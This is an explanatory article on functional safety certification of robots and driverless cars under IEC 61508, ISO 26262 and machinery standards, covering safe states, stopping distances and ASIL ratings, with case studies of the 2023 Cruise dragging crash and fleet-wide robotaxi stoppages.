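# Certifying that a robot fails safely: what IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and related standards ask of autonomous systems

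## What functional safety means and which standards apply to robots

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on some system in or around it acting correctly when a danger arises. For example, a press stops when a light curtain detects a hand, and a lift stays where it is when a switch detects an open door. Such a system cannot protect anyone if its sensor is dead or its software takes a wrong branch. International standards set out most of what is known about how to specify and build these systems, and what evidence should convince a sceptical outsider that they will work. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it for road vehicles as ISO 26262, and robots mostly come under other standards in the same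 family.

One example is a 300 kg warehouse robot that carries goods between racks, among people on foot, at up to 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. A laser scanner at the front sweeps a beam horizontally just above the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. A computer runs perception software, which locates people, racks and free floor from sensor data, and planning software, which picks a route and a speed. Electric drives with brakes turn and stop the wheels. At full speed the robot has about 340 joules of kinetic energy, roughly that of a 70 kg adult jogging, and it travels 15 cm for every tenth of a second the electronics take to react.

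A driverless car has the same kinds of parts, but it is harder to make safe because it moves at road speed among the public, has no driver to take over, and can kill someone by stopping in the wrong lane.

### Hazards and safety functions

The IEC's guide to its own standard (IEC, 2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury to people or damage to their health, including harm that reaches them indirectly through damage to property or the environment. Harm is the injury or damage. In the wording of the process-industry standard IEC 61511, reproduced in Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The robot's moving mass is a hazard whenever it drives. The size of the risk depends on how often people step into its path and how badly a collision injures them, which can range from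 a bruised shin in an open aisle to a crushed chest against a rack. The word "unacceptable" matters because some risk always remains, and somebody has to judge how much is tolerable.

Many protective measures are not functional safety. IEC's guide gives the example of an electric motor that may overheat. A thermal sensor in the windings that cuts the power is functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, although it guards against the same hazard. A fence around the robot's aisles is not functional safety either, because it doesn't detect anything or make decisions. If the fence has a gate, a switch that cuts power to the drives when the gate opens is functional safety.

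The guide prioritizes removing or reducing a hazard by design. Gearing the drives so that they cannot exceed 0.75 m/s would cut the robot's kinetic energy at top speed by three quarters, without any sensing or computation. But warehouse operators want the higher speed, so a control system has to handle part of the hazard.

The action that the control system must then perform is called a safety function. In the guide's example, a machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts for cleaning. Hazard analysis shows that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. Risk assessment determines how certain this action must be, here safety integrity level (SIL) 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, where a higher level means a lower likelihood of dangerous failure. A safety function for the robot has the same form.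 When a person is nearer than a set distance in the direction of travel, the drives must lose power and the brakes must stop the robot before it touches the person. This function also needs a stated integrity level.

A safety function depends on the whole chain from sensor to brake. For the blade machine, IEC counts the interlock switch, the circuit, the contactors, the motor and the brake as one safety-related system. In general, it also includes any critical action by a human operator. A highly rated scanner therefore can't make up for a mediocre brake circuit in a robot's stop function. A robot that stops in time on dry concrete may not do so on a wet floor, so a specification is incomplete unless it covers floor conditions.

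When one system carries out several safety functions with different integrity levels, IEC 61508 applies the requirements of the highest level to the entire system unless the functions are sufficiently independent of one another. The same reasoning applies to non-safety software that runs alongside a safety function and could interfere with it. If the stop function ran on the robot's planning computer without such independence, the entire route planner would have to be developed as rigorously as the stop function, which is a large part of why designers keep the two separate.

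Reliability, unlike either kind of safety, concerns whether the machine does its job. A warehouse robot that refuses to move is unreliable, but it is safe for pedestrians. *Failures and Failure Classification*, lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains how IEC 61508 reflects this difference by separating dangerous failures from safe ones. A dangerous failure keeps a safety function from operating when it is needed. A safe failure triggers the function when it is not needed, which interrupts production or service but does not reduce safety. For example, a failure is safe if the scanner reports a person who is not there, and dangerous if the scanner stops detecting people and reports a clear aisle.

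In practice the two properties affect each other more than their definitions suggest. Staff are tempted to disable the scanner on a robot that halts forty times a shift for pedestrians who aren't there, and Lundteigen and Rausand give a detector left in bypass mode as an example of an operational failure.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failure, fault and error, although the words are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. In the definitions that Lundteigen and Rausand use, a failure is the event in which an item loses its ability to perform a required function, and a fault is the state of being unable to perform it. An error is a discrepancy between an actual value or condition and the correct one, and it may be small enough that the item still meets its requirement. For example, a robot that must stop within 0.8 m might stop in 0.5 m when new. If brake wear increases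 the distance to 0.6 m, the difference is an error. When the distance exceeds 0.8 m, the stop function fails, and the robot has a fault until someone replaces the brake lining.

In software, by contrast, the fault comes first, as a mistake in the code. It may lie dormant for years before some condition triggers it and causes a failure.

IEC 61508 divides failures by cause. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time and results from hardware degradation, such as a capacitor drying out or a relay contact welding shut. Engineers can still estimate a failure rate from a large number of relays. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a wrong specification or a design mistake. It can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation, not by replacing the part with an identical one. Systematic failures can also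 occur outside software. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of a valve installed in the wrong direction and a gas detector left covered after commissioning. A robot's equivalent would be a scanner mounted so high that its beam passes over a person lying on the floor.

Software has only systematic failures because it has nothing to wear out. Suppose the scanner code treats a missing echo as free space. If someone stands in the aisle wearing trousers too dark to reflect enough of the beam, the robot drives on. Every robot in the fleet will do the same whenever those conditions recur, since they all run the same code. A second computer protects against a dried-out capacitor because two capacitors seldom dry out in the same hour, but if it runs a copy of the same program, it will fail together with the first. This is a common-cause failure, in which several redundant channels fail from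 one cause.

There is still a reasonable argument for giving software a failure rate. Lundteigen and Rausand accept that a systematic failure can be treated as random if the condition that triggers it occurs at random, and dark trousers appear in the aisle more or less at random. But the resulting rate depends on both the code and the warehouse, so it would change if the company issued black uniforms. A relay's failure rate also changes with heat and load, but its manufacturer can list those conditions. Nobody can do the same for an unknown software fault, because the conditions that trigger it are also unknown.

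The boundary is also unclear on the hardware side. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Morgan (2018) found the definition of random hardware failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that flip a bit in memory. The chip need not have degraded, and it may work normally a moment later. It is sensible to count such disturbances as random hardware failures, even when the visible symptom is a misbehaving program, because they have a physical cause and a rate that engineers can estimate.

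According to Lundteigen and Rausand, manufacturers' published failure rates mainly reflect random hardware failures during a component's useful life, on the assumption that good development practice has dealt with systematic failures. Users also see systematic failures and wear-out, and the rates they experience are often higher. A badly specified product can therefore still have a low published failure rate.

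### The family of standards

IEC 61508 has seven parts. Part 1 contains the general requirements, including those for hazard and risk analysis. Part 2 contains the requirements for the electrical and electronic system, and Part 3 those for software. Part 4 contains the definitions. The last three parts are guidance. Part 5 gives example methods for setting integrity levels, Part 6 explains how to apply Parts 2 and 3, and Part 7 lists techniques. The standard is deliberately generic, and IEC expects industry committees to base their own standards on it where they can.

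| Standard | What it covers | Bearing on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry | Complex components, such as a safety controller and its software |
| ISO 26262 | The same kinds of system in series-production road vehicles | None directly; central for the driverless car |
| ISO 13849-1 | Safety-related parts of machine controls, graded by performance level (PL) a to e | The stop function |
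| IEC 62061 | Safety-related control systems of machinery, graded by SIL | An alternative for the stop function |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | The main standard |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots (Part 1), their applications and cells (Part 2) | Relevant if the robot carries an arm |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, such as those that assist people at home | Relevant if the design moves to such a setting |

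To find which standards apply to a robot, it is best to start with what the robot does and who will be near it, and to consider the electronics later. Machinery standards come in three types. Type A standards set out principles for all machines, type B standards treat one aspect of safety across many machines, and type C standards cover one kind of machine in detail. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current ISO 10218-1, is a type C standard. According to its introduction, where a type C standard differs from a type A or B standard, the type C provisions prevail for machines built to it, so the search should start with type C.

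The warehouse robot moves goods without a driver, so it is a driverless industrial truck under ISO 3691-4, even if its maker calls it something else. If a robot arm is mounted on top, ISO 10218 applies to the arm. ISO 10218 covers workplaces that exclude the public and whose operators are working adults, so it does not cover an arm that serves coffee in a shopping centre. ISO has also dropped the term "collaborative robot" from Part 1 of ISO 10218, reasoning that only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

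The United States also has its own series of standards for industrial mobile robots, R15.08. Its third and last part came out in 2026 and covers the duties of companies that use the robots (Automation World, *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series*, 2026).

The type C standard refers to a separate standard for the control system. Machine builders usually choose ISO 13849-1. IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' research institute, has published a long guide to it, with example circuits that reach each performance level. IEC 62061 has much the same scope, and the overlap grew when IEC (2021) extended it to non-electrical technologies. The choice between the two now depends largely on habit and on how complex the electronics are.

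Suppliers use IEC 61508 directly for components that they sell into many industries, such as sensors and programmable controllers, and system builders use it where no suitable sector standard exists. The maker of a novel robot that falls outside the scope of every type C standard would therefore use IEC 61508, and would have to work out more on its own.

Driverless cars fall under ISO 26262, whose current edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers electrical and electronic safety systems in all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. It deals only with hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. If every part of a car works as designed but its perception software does not recognise a person in a wheelchair, the car has a functional insufficiency rather than a malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers that problem.

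### Where the revisions stand

Both central standards are being revised. On 13 November 2026, final voting closed on Parts 1 and 2 of the third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2026). In mid-November both parts were still in development and unpublished. The *Standards Development* page of the 61508 Association, a British industry group that helps draft the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 second edition remains in force until the third is published.

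The new Part 1 distinguishes more clearly between the integrity level a safety function needs and the "systematic capability" an element achieves, which measures how well its development guarded against systematic failures. It also has more detailed requirements on staff competence and a clarification on artificial intelligence. A practical change that may matter more to robot builders concerns complex sensors, such as 3D laser scanners. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultancy's overview, points out that mobile machinery lacks such sensors developed to IEC 61508, and that the third edition begins to address how builders can adopt ones developed to ISO 26262.

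The third edition of ISO 26262 has moved faster than forecast. *Automotive Standards Update*, from the consultancy Omnex, put the draft international standard, the complete text on which national bodies vote, in the last quarter of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. The twelve-week ballot on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026) opened on 14 October 2026, at least for Parts 5, 8 and 10, and runs into early January 2027. If the remaining stages took only the six months or so that Omnex allowed, the new edition would appear in 2027. That looks tight for a standard with a dozen parts, and 2028 remains plausible. Car makers meanwhile work to the 2018 edition, whose software part ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024.

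Among the machinery standards, ISO 10218 was revised in 2025, and IEC's five-page *Amendment 2* (2026) changed IEC 62061 in March 2026.

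## Choosing the state a robot should fail into

Someone must decide that stopping is the right response to a failure before specifying a stop function for the warehouse robot. IEC 61508 defines a safe state as the state of the controlled equipment when it is safe. ISO 26262 defines it as an operating mode, after a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. Neither definition mentions standing still or switching off, so the choice of state remains open. A note to the IEC definition adds that a machine may pass through intermediate safe states before the final one, and that some safe states last only while something continues to control the machine. This matters little for a drill press, but a robot standing on two legs is safe only while a controller keeps it balanced.

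A state is safe only with respect to a particular hazard. A stationary robot can't run anyone over, but if its battery is overheating, stopping in an aisle full of cardboard could start a fire.

### Stopping, slowing down or carrying on

A fail-safe machine stops performing its function when something breaks. The warehouse robot's brakes can work this way. Springs press the linings on, and an electromagnet holds them off while current flows. A cut wire, a flat battery or a crashed computer can then each stop the robot, and the designer doesn't have to foresee which will happen. This is a strong argument for fail-safe design, and most machinery uses it. However, the stopped robot does no work and becomes an obstacle wherever it happens to be.

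A fail-degraded machine keeps part of its function. If the robot loses a camera that detects overhanging loads but still has its scanner, it could creep to a parking bay at 0.3 m/s, with about 14 joules of kinetic energy instead of 340, and leave the aisle free. But engineers must also specify and test this creeping mode, and it is acceptable only if the speed limit and the remaining sensor are trustworthy enough by themselves.

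A driverless car at 100 km/h has no equivalent of the spring-loaded brake. Even a firm stop at 3 m/s² takes 9 seconds and about 130 m, and something has to steer the whole way. The steering must therefore be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a first failure. This requires a second motor, a second power supply and a second computer, separated enough from the first set that one cause doesn't disable both. This duplication is expensive, and worth the money only where the machine cannot reach a safe state quickly. After one failure the car has no backup left, so it should end its trip.

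### Stop categories and safe torque off

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three types of stop. In a category 0 stop, the control system immediately removes power from the drives, and friction and any brakes bring the machine to rest. In a category 1 stop, the drives brake the machine under control and lose power once it is stationary. In a category 2 stop, the drives brake the machine under control but stay powered afterwards. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that keeping the machine still does not depend on powered drives.

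Safe torque off is a function inside a motor drive that prevents the motor from producing torque. It typically blocks the signals that switch the drive's power transistors, while the drive stays connected to its supply. The wiring is therefore still live, so an electrician needs a separate isolator. Safe torque off also does not brake the motor. If rolling resistance alone slows the warehouse robot at 0.2 m/s², the robot will coast for 5.6 m from full speed, and on a ramp it may not stop at all. Safe torque off therefore has to be combined with mechanical brakes.

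Category 1 is usually the better stop for this robot. Steady braking by the motors keeps the load on the deck, whereas slamming on the brakes may throw it off. But the drives have to keep working for another second or so, so the design needs a timer that removes torque and applies the brakes if the robot is still moving after that time.

### The time available

The robot must also detect a fault, react to it and reach its safe state before anyone is harmed. In ISO 26262, the time limit is the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The IEC 61508 equivalent is process safety time, which runs from a dangerous failure to the moment by which the protective action must be complete. Both limits depend on the machine and its surroundings, so a faster processor shortens the response without extending the time available.

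Sometimes a system cannot reach its safe state within the interval, as when a car on a motorway loses part of its steering. For such cases, ISO 26262 allows emergency operation, a fallback mode that is tolerable for a limited period. Part 10 of the standard, which provides guidance, explains both intervals using an example control system (ISO, 2018).

The time the warehouse robot takes to stop determines how far away its scanner must detect people. Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s, starts braking 0.3 s after a person enters the scanner's field, and then slows at 1.5 m/s². It travels 0.45 m before braking and 0.75 m while braking, so it stops after 1.2 m and 1.3 s. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the usual design figure for walking speed in machine safety, covers another 2.1 m. The scanner must therefore detect people at about 3.3 m, plus margins for measurement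 error, brake wear and an arm or head that reaches ahead of the legs the scanner detects.

In general, with robot speed v, reaction time t, braking a and walking speed w, the distance is vt + v²/2a + w(t + v/a). Small changes to the assumptions have large effects:

| Case | Robot travels | Person walks | Detection distance before margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.20 m | 2.08 m | 3.28 m |
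| Reaction takes 0.6 s | 1.65 m | 2.56 m | 4.21 m |
| Wet floor halves the braking | 1.95 m | 3.68 m | 5.63 m |
| Robot drives at 0.75 m/s | 0.41 m | 1.28 m | 1.69 m |

The 0.3 s must be the worst case, including the slowest run of the software, and it assumes everything works. If the scanner freezes just before someone steps into range, and a self-test takes 0.2 s to detect the fault, the robot and the person get another 0.62 m closer before the reaction starts. A design that must allow for this coincidence needs 3.9 m.

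A designer who allows only for the robot's own 1.2 m of travel protects only people who stand still. The larger figure is conservative, because most people stop or step aside, but it also protects someone who keeps walking while looking at a phone. It also means that the robot has to slow down before a blind corner where the scanner covers only 2 m of the crossing aisle, because no setting of the protective field makes 1.5 m/s acceptable there.

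### Robots that fall when they lose power

The machines discussed so far stay more or less where they are when they lose power, but a humanoid falls over. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of a study group at the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body. The average humanoid in its survey is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m in a fall, it releases about 520 joules, one and a half times the warehouse robot's kinetic energy at full speed.

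ISO is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The robots may have legs or wheels, but the standard applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Its sponsors at ISO pointed out in their proposal that ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not deal with industrial settings. In June 2026 the text was a committee draft, an early stage at which requirements can still change a good deal.

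Makers have two main ways around the problem. In a powered stop, the robot plants both feet and stands still with its motors on. This is a category 2 stop, so it cannot serve as the emergency stop under IEC 60204-1. In a controlled descent, the robot kneels, sits or curls up and then removes power, as in category 1. The descent fits the existing rules better, but both methods depend on working joints, sensors and balance software, and the failure may be in any of those.

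Prather and Keller also point out that safety standards commonly require a stop to introduce no new hazards. A humanoid that is already moving may have to take another step or swing its arms to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone. They conclude that designers can reduce the risk from instability but cannot eliminate the hazard. There is also no standard test for a balance function. Failures per hour are a poor measure of such a function because whether the robot recovers depends on the floor, the load and the size of the shove.

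They give the example of a robot that becomes practically motionless when a person enters a zone around it, in a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power. The zone might have a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its velocity. This is sensible for one bystander, but with people on both sides the robot has no safe direction to fall. Keeping 1.6 m around the robot clear would also rule out much of the close work companies want humanoids for.

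### The minimal risk condition and the Cruise crash

For driverless cars, the final safe state is usually called the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, considers the name misleading, because the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense and J3016 states that safety is outside its scope. A car can be in a minimal risk condition at the kerb or in the middle lane, and somebody still has to decide which is safer at a given moment. On 2 October 2023, software at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, got that decision wrong.

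At about half past nine that evening, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side, which a pedestrian had entered against her signal. The Cruise car accelerated towards her as she crossed its lane, because its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She cleared that lane, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in front of the Nissan. The Nissan's driver, who fled afterwards, hit her at 35 km/h without braking, and the impact threw her into the Cruise car's path.

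The Cruise car was travelling at 31 km/h when it began to brake, a quarter of a second before impact, and had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it struck the woman. Its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.8 s after the impact, with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. It stopped for good only because her body was obstructing a wheel, and the mismatch in wheel rotation put the car into a degraded mode. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have gone on for up to 30 m.

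The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, which filed the results with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The collision detection system used the last tracking data from the car's lidar (laser ranging) sensors to locate the impact. Just before impact, those sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg. The system placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but because of a labelling error in its map, the software did not accept the position and the car drove on.

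The software treated every struck object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so its failure to recognise the pedestrian did not affect the pull-over, but her position did. Exponent also judged that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that it may not have been able to, but Koopman cites a calculation in the same analysis that braking when she entered the lane, 6.6 m ahead, would have prevented contact. At the car's speed, braking hard at 8 m/s² would take 4.2 m, leaving just under 0.3 s to react, which is feasible for a machine but hardly for a person.

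Cruise's handling of the aftermath made matters worse for the company. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation is in the same filing, more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. Staff played the video, or tried to over poor connections, without mentioning the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quoted the recall as saying that the defect could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Fortune (2023) reported Cruise's estimate that, without the software change, a similar crash could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

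Koopman recommends that after a collision, the car stay where it is until someone has located every pedestrian nearby, including anyone under the vehicle. Cruise's remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman suspects that the designers had it move so soon because the public had heavily criticized Cruise for stalled cars that blocked streets.

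### Fleets that stop in traffic

Later events at other companies supported that criticism. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes to ask a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the surge in requests created a backlog. Cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also took down mobile networks, which remote help depends on.

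*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites Waymo's count of 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to fetch it. The rest, up to 64 by the city's estimate, were still enough to disrupt emergency services. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on the phone to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

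Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer cars will be stranded, but each crossing will rely more on the car's software, and a person will have less chance to catch a mistake.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in the road in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries, and said the failure was suspected of triggering the cars' safety stops. The Republic described some passengers who were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Gioino (2026) put the longest waits at two hours.

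In a safety analysis of one car, a stop in lane might reasonably count as acceptable because it is rare and brief. But a hundred cars that share software and a data link can all stop at once, which has to be analysed as a single event. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some Waymo cars in the power cut were also blocking others, so a company might have to free them in a particular order.

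Waiting can also drain the battery. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in the city's holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. A car that can still drive can clear the lane when someone finds it a route, but one with a flat battery needs a tow truck.

### Signs of a badly chosen safe state

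A designer can look for problems before the robot is built. One warning sign is a safe state that depends on the surroundings. For the warehouse robot, standing still is safe in an open aisle but not in front of a fire exit, or just past a corner where a forklift driver cannot see anything so low. The specification should list such places and keep the robot from entering one unless it detects that its way out is clear.

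A safe state is also suspect if the robot needs the failed part to reach it. The designer can assume that each component used in the transition has failed, one at a time, and check whether the robot still gets there. Cruise's pull-over fails this check because it relied on the same tracking data that had just given the wrong position for the pedestrian. A spring-loaded brake passes for most electrical faults, but not for an oily lining.

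The hardest problem to spot is a hazard created by the safe state, because the analysis tends to end when the robot stops. If the warehouse robot has pinned someone against a rack, its fail-safe brakes will hold it there, and cutting the power will keep them engaged. The robot therefore needs a brake release that a colleague can find and work by hand, and it must roll easily enough for that person to push its 300 kg away.

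## Analysing hazards and setting the required integrity level

The warehouse robot's stop function needs an integrity level as well as a safe state, and that level should depend on the danger, not on what available components can achieve. Car makers determine the level through hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which they carry out early under ISO 26262, when the design is little more than a list of functions. Machine builders assess risks under ISO 12100, the type A standard on the subject, and then rate each safety function under ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061. The European Union also requires this risk assessment by law. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that a new Machinery Regulation, with rules on autonomous machines, will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027.

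### From the machine's limits to a list of malfunctions

The analyst starts by writing down what the machine is, what it connects to and where it will work. For the robot, this includes its weight, top speed and loads, the floors and ramps, and the people nearby. *Automated driving vehicles on company premises*, guidance from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), distinguishes premises open to the public, restricted areas with limited access, and restricted areas with no access. The same robot may need no person detection in a closed area but have to detect toddlers sitting on the floor in a shop. The description should also include foreseeable misuse, such as staff riding on the deck.

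Next comes a list of malfunctions, in terms of what the machine does, whichever part broke. Many analysts use guide words, a technique from the chemical industry, where it is the core of a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They take one function and apply each word to it in turn. For "brake when a person is within the detection distance", the list might begin like this:

| Guide word | Malfunction | Possible result |
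|---|---|---|
| No | The robot does not brake | It hits the person at full speed |
| Less | It brakes too weakly | It hits the person at reduced speed |
| Late | It starts braking half a second late | It travels another 0.75 m |
| Unintended | It brakes hard with nobody there | The load slides off the deck |
| Too short | It releases the brakes while the person is still in front | It sets off again into the person |

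The last row resembles what the Cruise car did in San Francisco. An analyst who thinks only of "brake failure" is unlikely to list it.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the individual parts. For each part, an engineer lists the ways it can fail, what each failure does to the machine, and how someone would notice it. For example, a relay may power the magnet that holds off a robot's brakes. People notice if the relay sticks open, because the robot halts, but if it welds shut, the brakes stay off and nobody notices until the next stop. FMEA covers single failures thoroughly but tends to miss combinations, because the engineer analyses each failure separately.

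A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as "the robot does not stop for a person", and works down to its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough to produce the event above it, such as a blind scanner, a controller that sends no stop signal, or brakes that stay off. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present. For example, if the brake magnet has two relays in series, both must weld before the brakes stay off. If the causes are independent and their probabilities are small, analysts add the probabilities at an OR gate and multiply them at an AND gate.

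Suppose each relay has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having welded by the time a person appears, and the scanner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being blind. If the relays fail independently, the chance that both have welded is 1 in a million, a hundredth of the scanner's, and a third relay would be a waste of money. But one current surge can weld both relays at once, which makes the chance of losing both much higher than 1 in a million.

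FMEA and fault trees need a design to analyse, so they matter more later, when engineers calculate hardware failure rates. At the concept stage, engineers rely mainly on guide words. All three methods start from something going wrong, so hazards that involve no fault need other methods.

### Severity, exposure and controllability in ISO 26262

The danger of a malfunction depends on where it happens, so the analyst combines each malfunction with operating situations. ISO 26262 calls each combination a hazardous event, and the analyst rates it on three scales. The ratings assume that the system has no internal safety mechanisms. Otherwise a designer could cite a safety mechanism to justify a lower integrity requirement for that same mechanism.

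Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that the victim may not survive. Exposure describes how often the car is in the situation. E4 stands for more than 10% of operating time, E3 for 1% to 10%, E2 for less than 1%, and E1 for situations that most drivers meet less than once a year. Controllability describes whether the driver, or someone else involved, can prevent the harm. At C1 at least 99% of drivers would manage it, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than that. The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL):

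| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 with E4 | B | C | D |
| S3 with E3, or S2 with E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 with E2, S2 with E3, or S1 with E4 | QM | A | B |
| S3 with E1, S2 with E2, or S1 with E3 | QM | QM | A |
| Anything lower | QM | QM | QM |

QM means that ordinary quality management is enough. Only S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D, and each step down in any one rating lowers the level by one until it reaches QM. A shortcut is to add the three digits: a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Adding makes sense because the steps in exposure and controllability are roughly factors of ten.

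Suppose the driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street. Its computer detects a pedestrian on a crossing and requests braking, but a fault in the brake controller loses the request. An impact at that speed can kill, so the severity is S3. Pedestrians cross in front of the car on almost every city trip, so the exposure is E4. Nobody is in the driver's seat, and the pedestrian has perhaps a second to jump clear, so the controllability is C3. Together, these three ratings give ASIL D.

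The analyst then writes a safety goal, a top-level requirement that carries this level, such as "the car shall brake whenever its computer requests braking for a person ahead". The goal also needs a safe state and a fault tolerant time interval. If several hazardous events share a goal, the highest of their levels applies. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts braking and steering at ASIL D, but perception at only ASIL B. A perception fault can also keep the car from braking, so the lower level is defensible only if the designers split the requirement between independent channels.

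Changing the controllability rating alone can move the result by two levels. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial car projects, describes a car that is slowing from 40 km/h at a junction when a fault makes it produce unwanted drive force. A pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 m ahead. The engineers rated severity S3 and exposure E4, and they rated controllability C1 because a driver has room to intervene. These ratings gave ASIL B. A language model gave the same severity and exposure but chose C3, which made it ASIL D. The model's answer was wrong for a car with a driver, but it would be more defensible than the engineers' answer if the same car had no driver.

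### Ratings for cars without drivers

The original scale assumes a human who can brake or steer to avoid harm. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) notes that some systems move to higher ASILs as automation leaves drivers less available to help. It lists rear-view camera outages at ASIL B, and a human driver without the camera can still turn round and look. In a driverless car, C3 becomes the normal rating, leaving only severity and exposure to distinguish hazards.

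A designer could reasonably give the driver's role to other equipment, such as an independent emergency brake. The hazard analysis would then rely on the brake as it once relied on the driver, but the brake would need an integrity level of its own. Remote staff are a weaker substitute. Even the five seconds that Cruise's staff took to connect would be too long when a car at 40 km/h reaches a pedestrian 33 m ahead in three seconds.

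Exposure has a different weakness, because it depends on how finely the analyst divides up situations. Driving on a city street is rated E4, but driving on one at night, in rain, with a child between parked cars is much rarer, and adding enough detail would reduce any situation to E1. ISO 26262 forbids detail that inappropriately lowers the ASIL, but what counts as inappropriate is still a matter of judgement.

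Analysts have decades of records about where and how people drive conventional cars, but no such records for a new kind of service. A scale designed for individual cars also may not suit a fleet. Cruise's estimate of how often its 2023 crash could recur implies that a car covering 50,000 miles a year would meet that situation once in 200 to 2,000 years. That is E1 at most, which gives no more than ASIL A even with S3 and C3. But a fleet of 1,000 such cars running the same software would meet it between once every two years and five times a year.

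Competent analysts may also disagree. Two engineers independently reviewed each case that Wu and colleagues collected, and they agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior colleague settled the rest. Disagreement is probably greater in ordinary practice, because these reviewers had prepared with the same calibration exercises and were checking ratings produced in earlier workshops. Even if two engineers agreed 90% of the time on each of S, E and C, they would agree on all three in only 73% of cases, assuming that disagreements on the three ratings were independent.

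Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that some of this disagreement is legitimate, and that five experienced engineers would build five different fault trees for the same system. This claim is based on experience, not measurement, but it is plausible. Siddique also gives the example of a humanoid whose arm moves unexpectedly, where the severity is low in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Recording the reason beside each rating therefore helps whoever moves the robot to a new site check whether that reason still holds.

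### The risk graph for machinery

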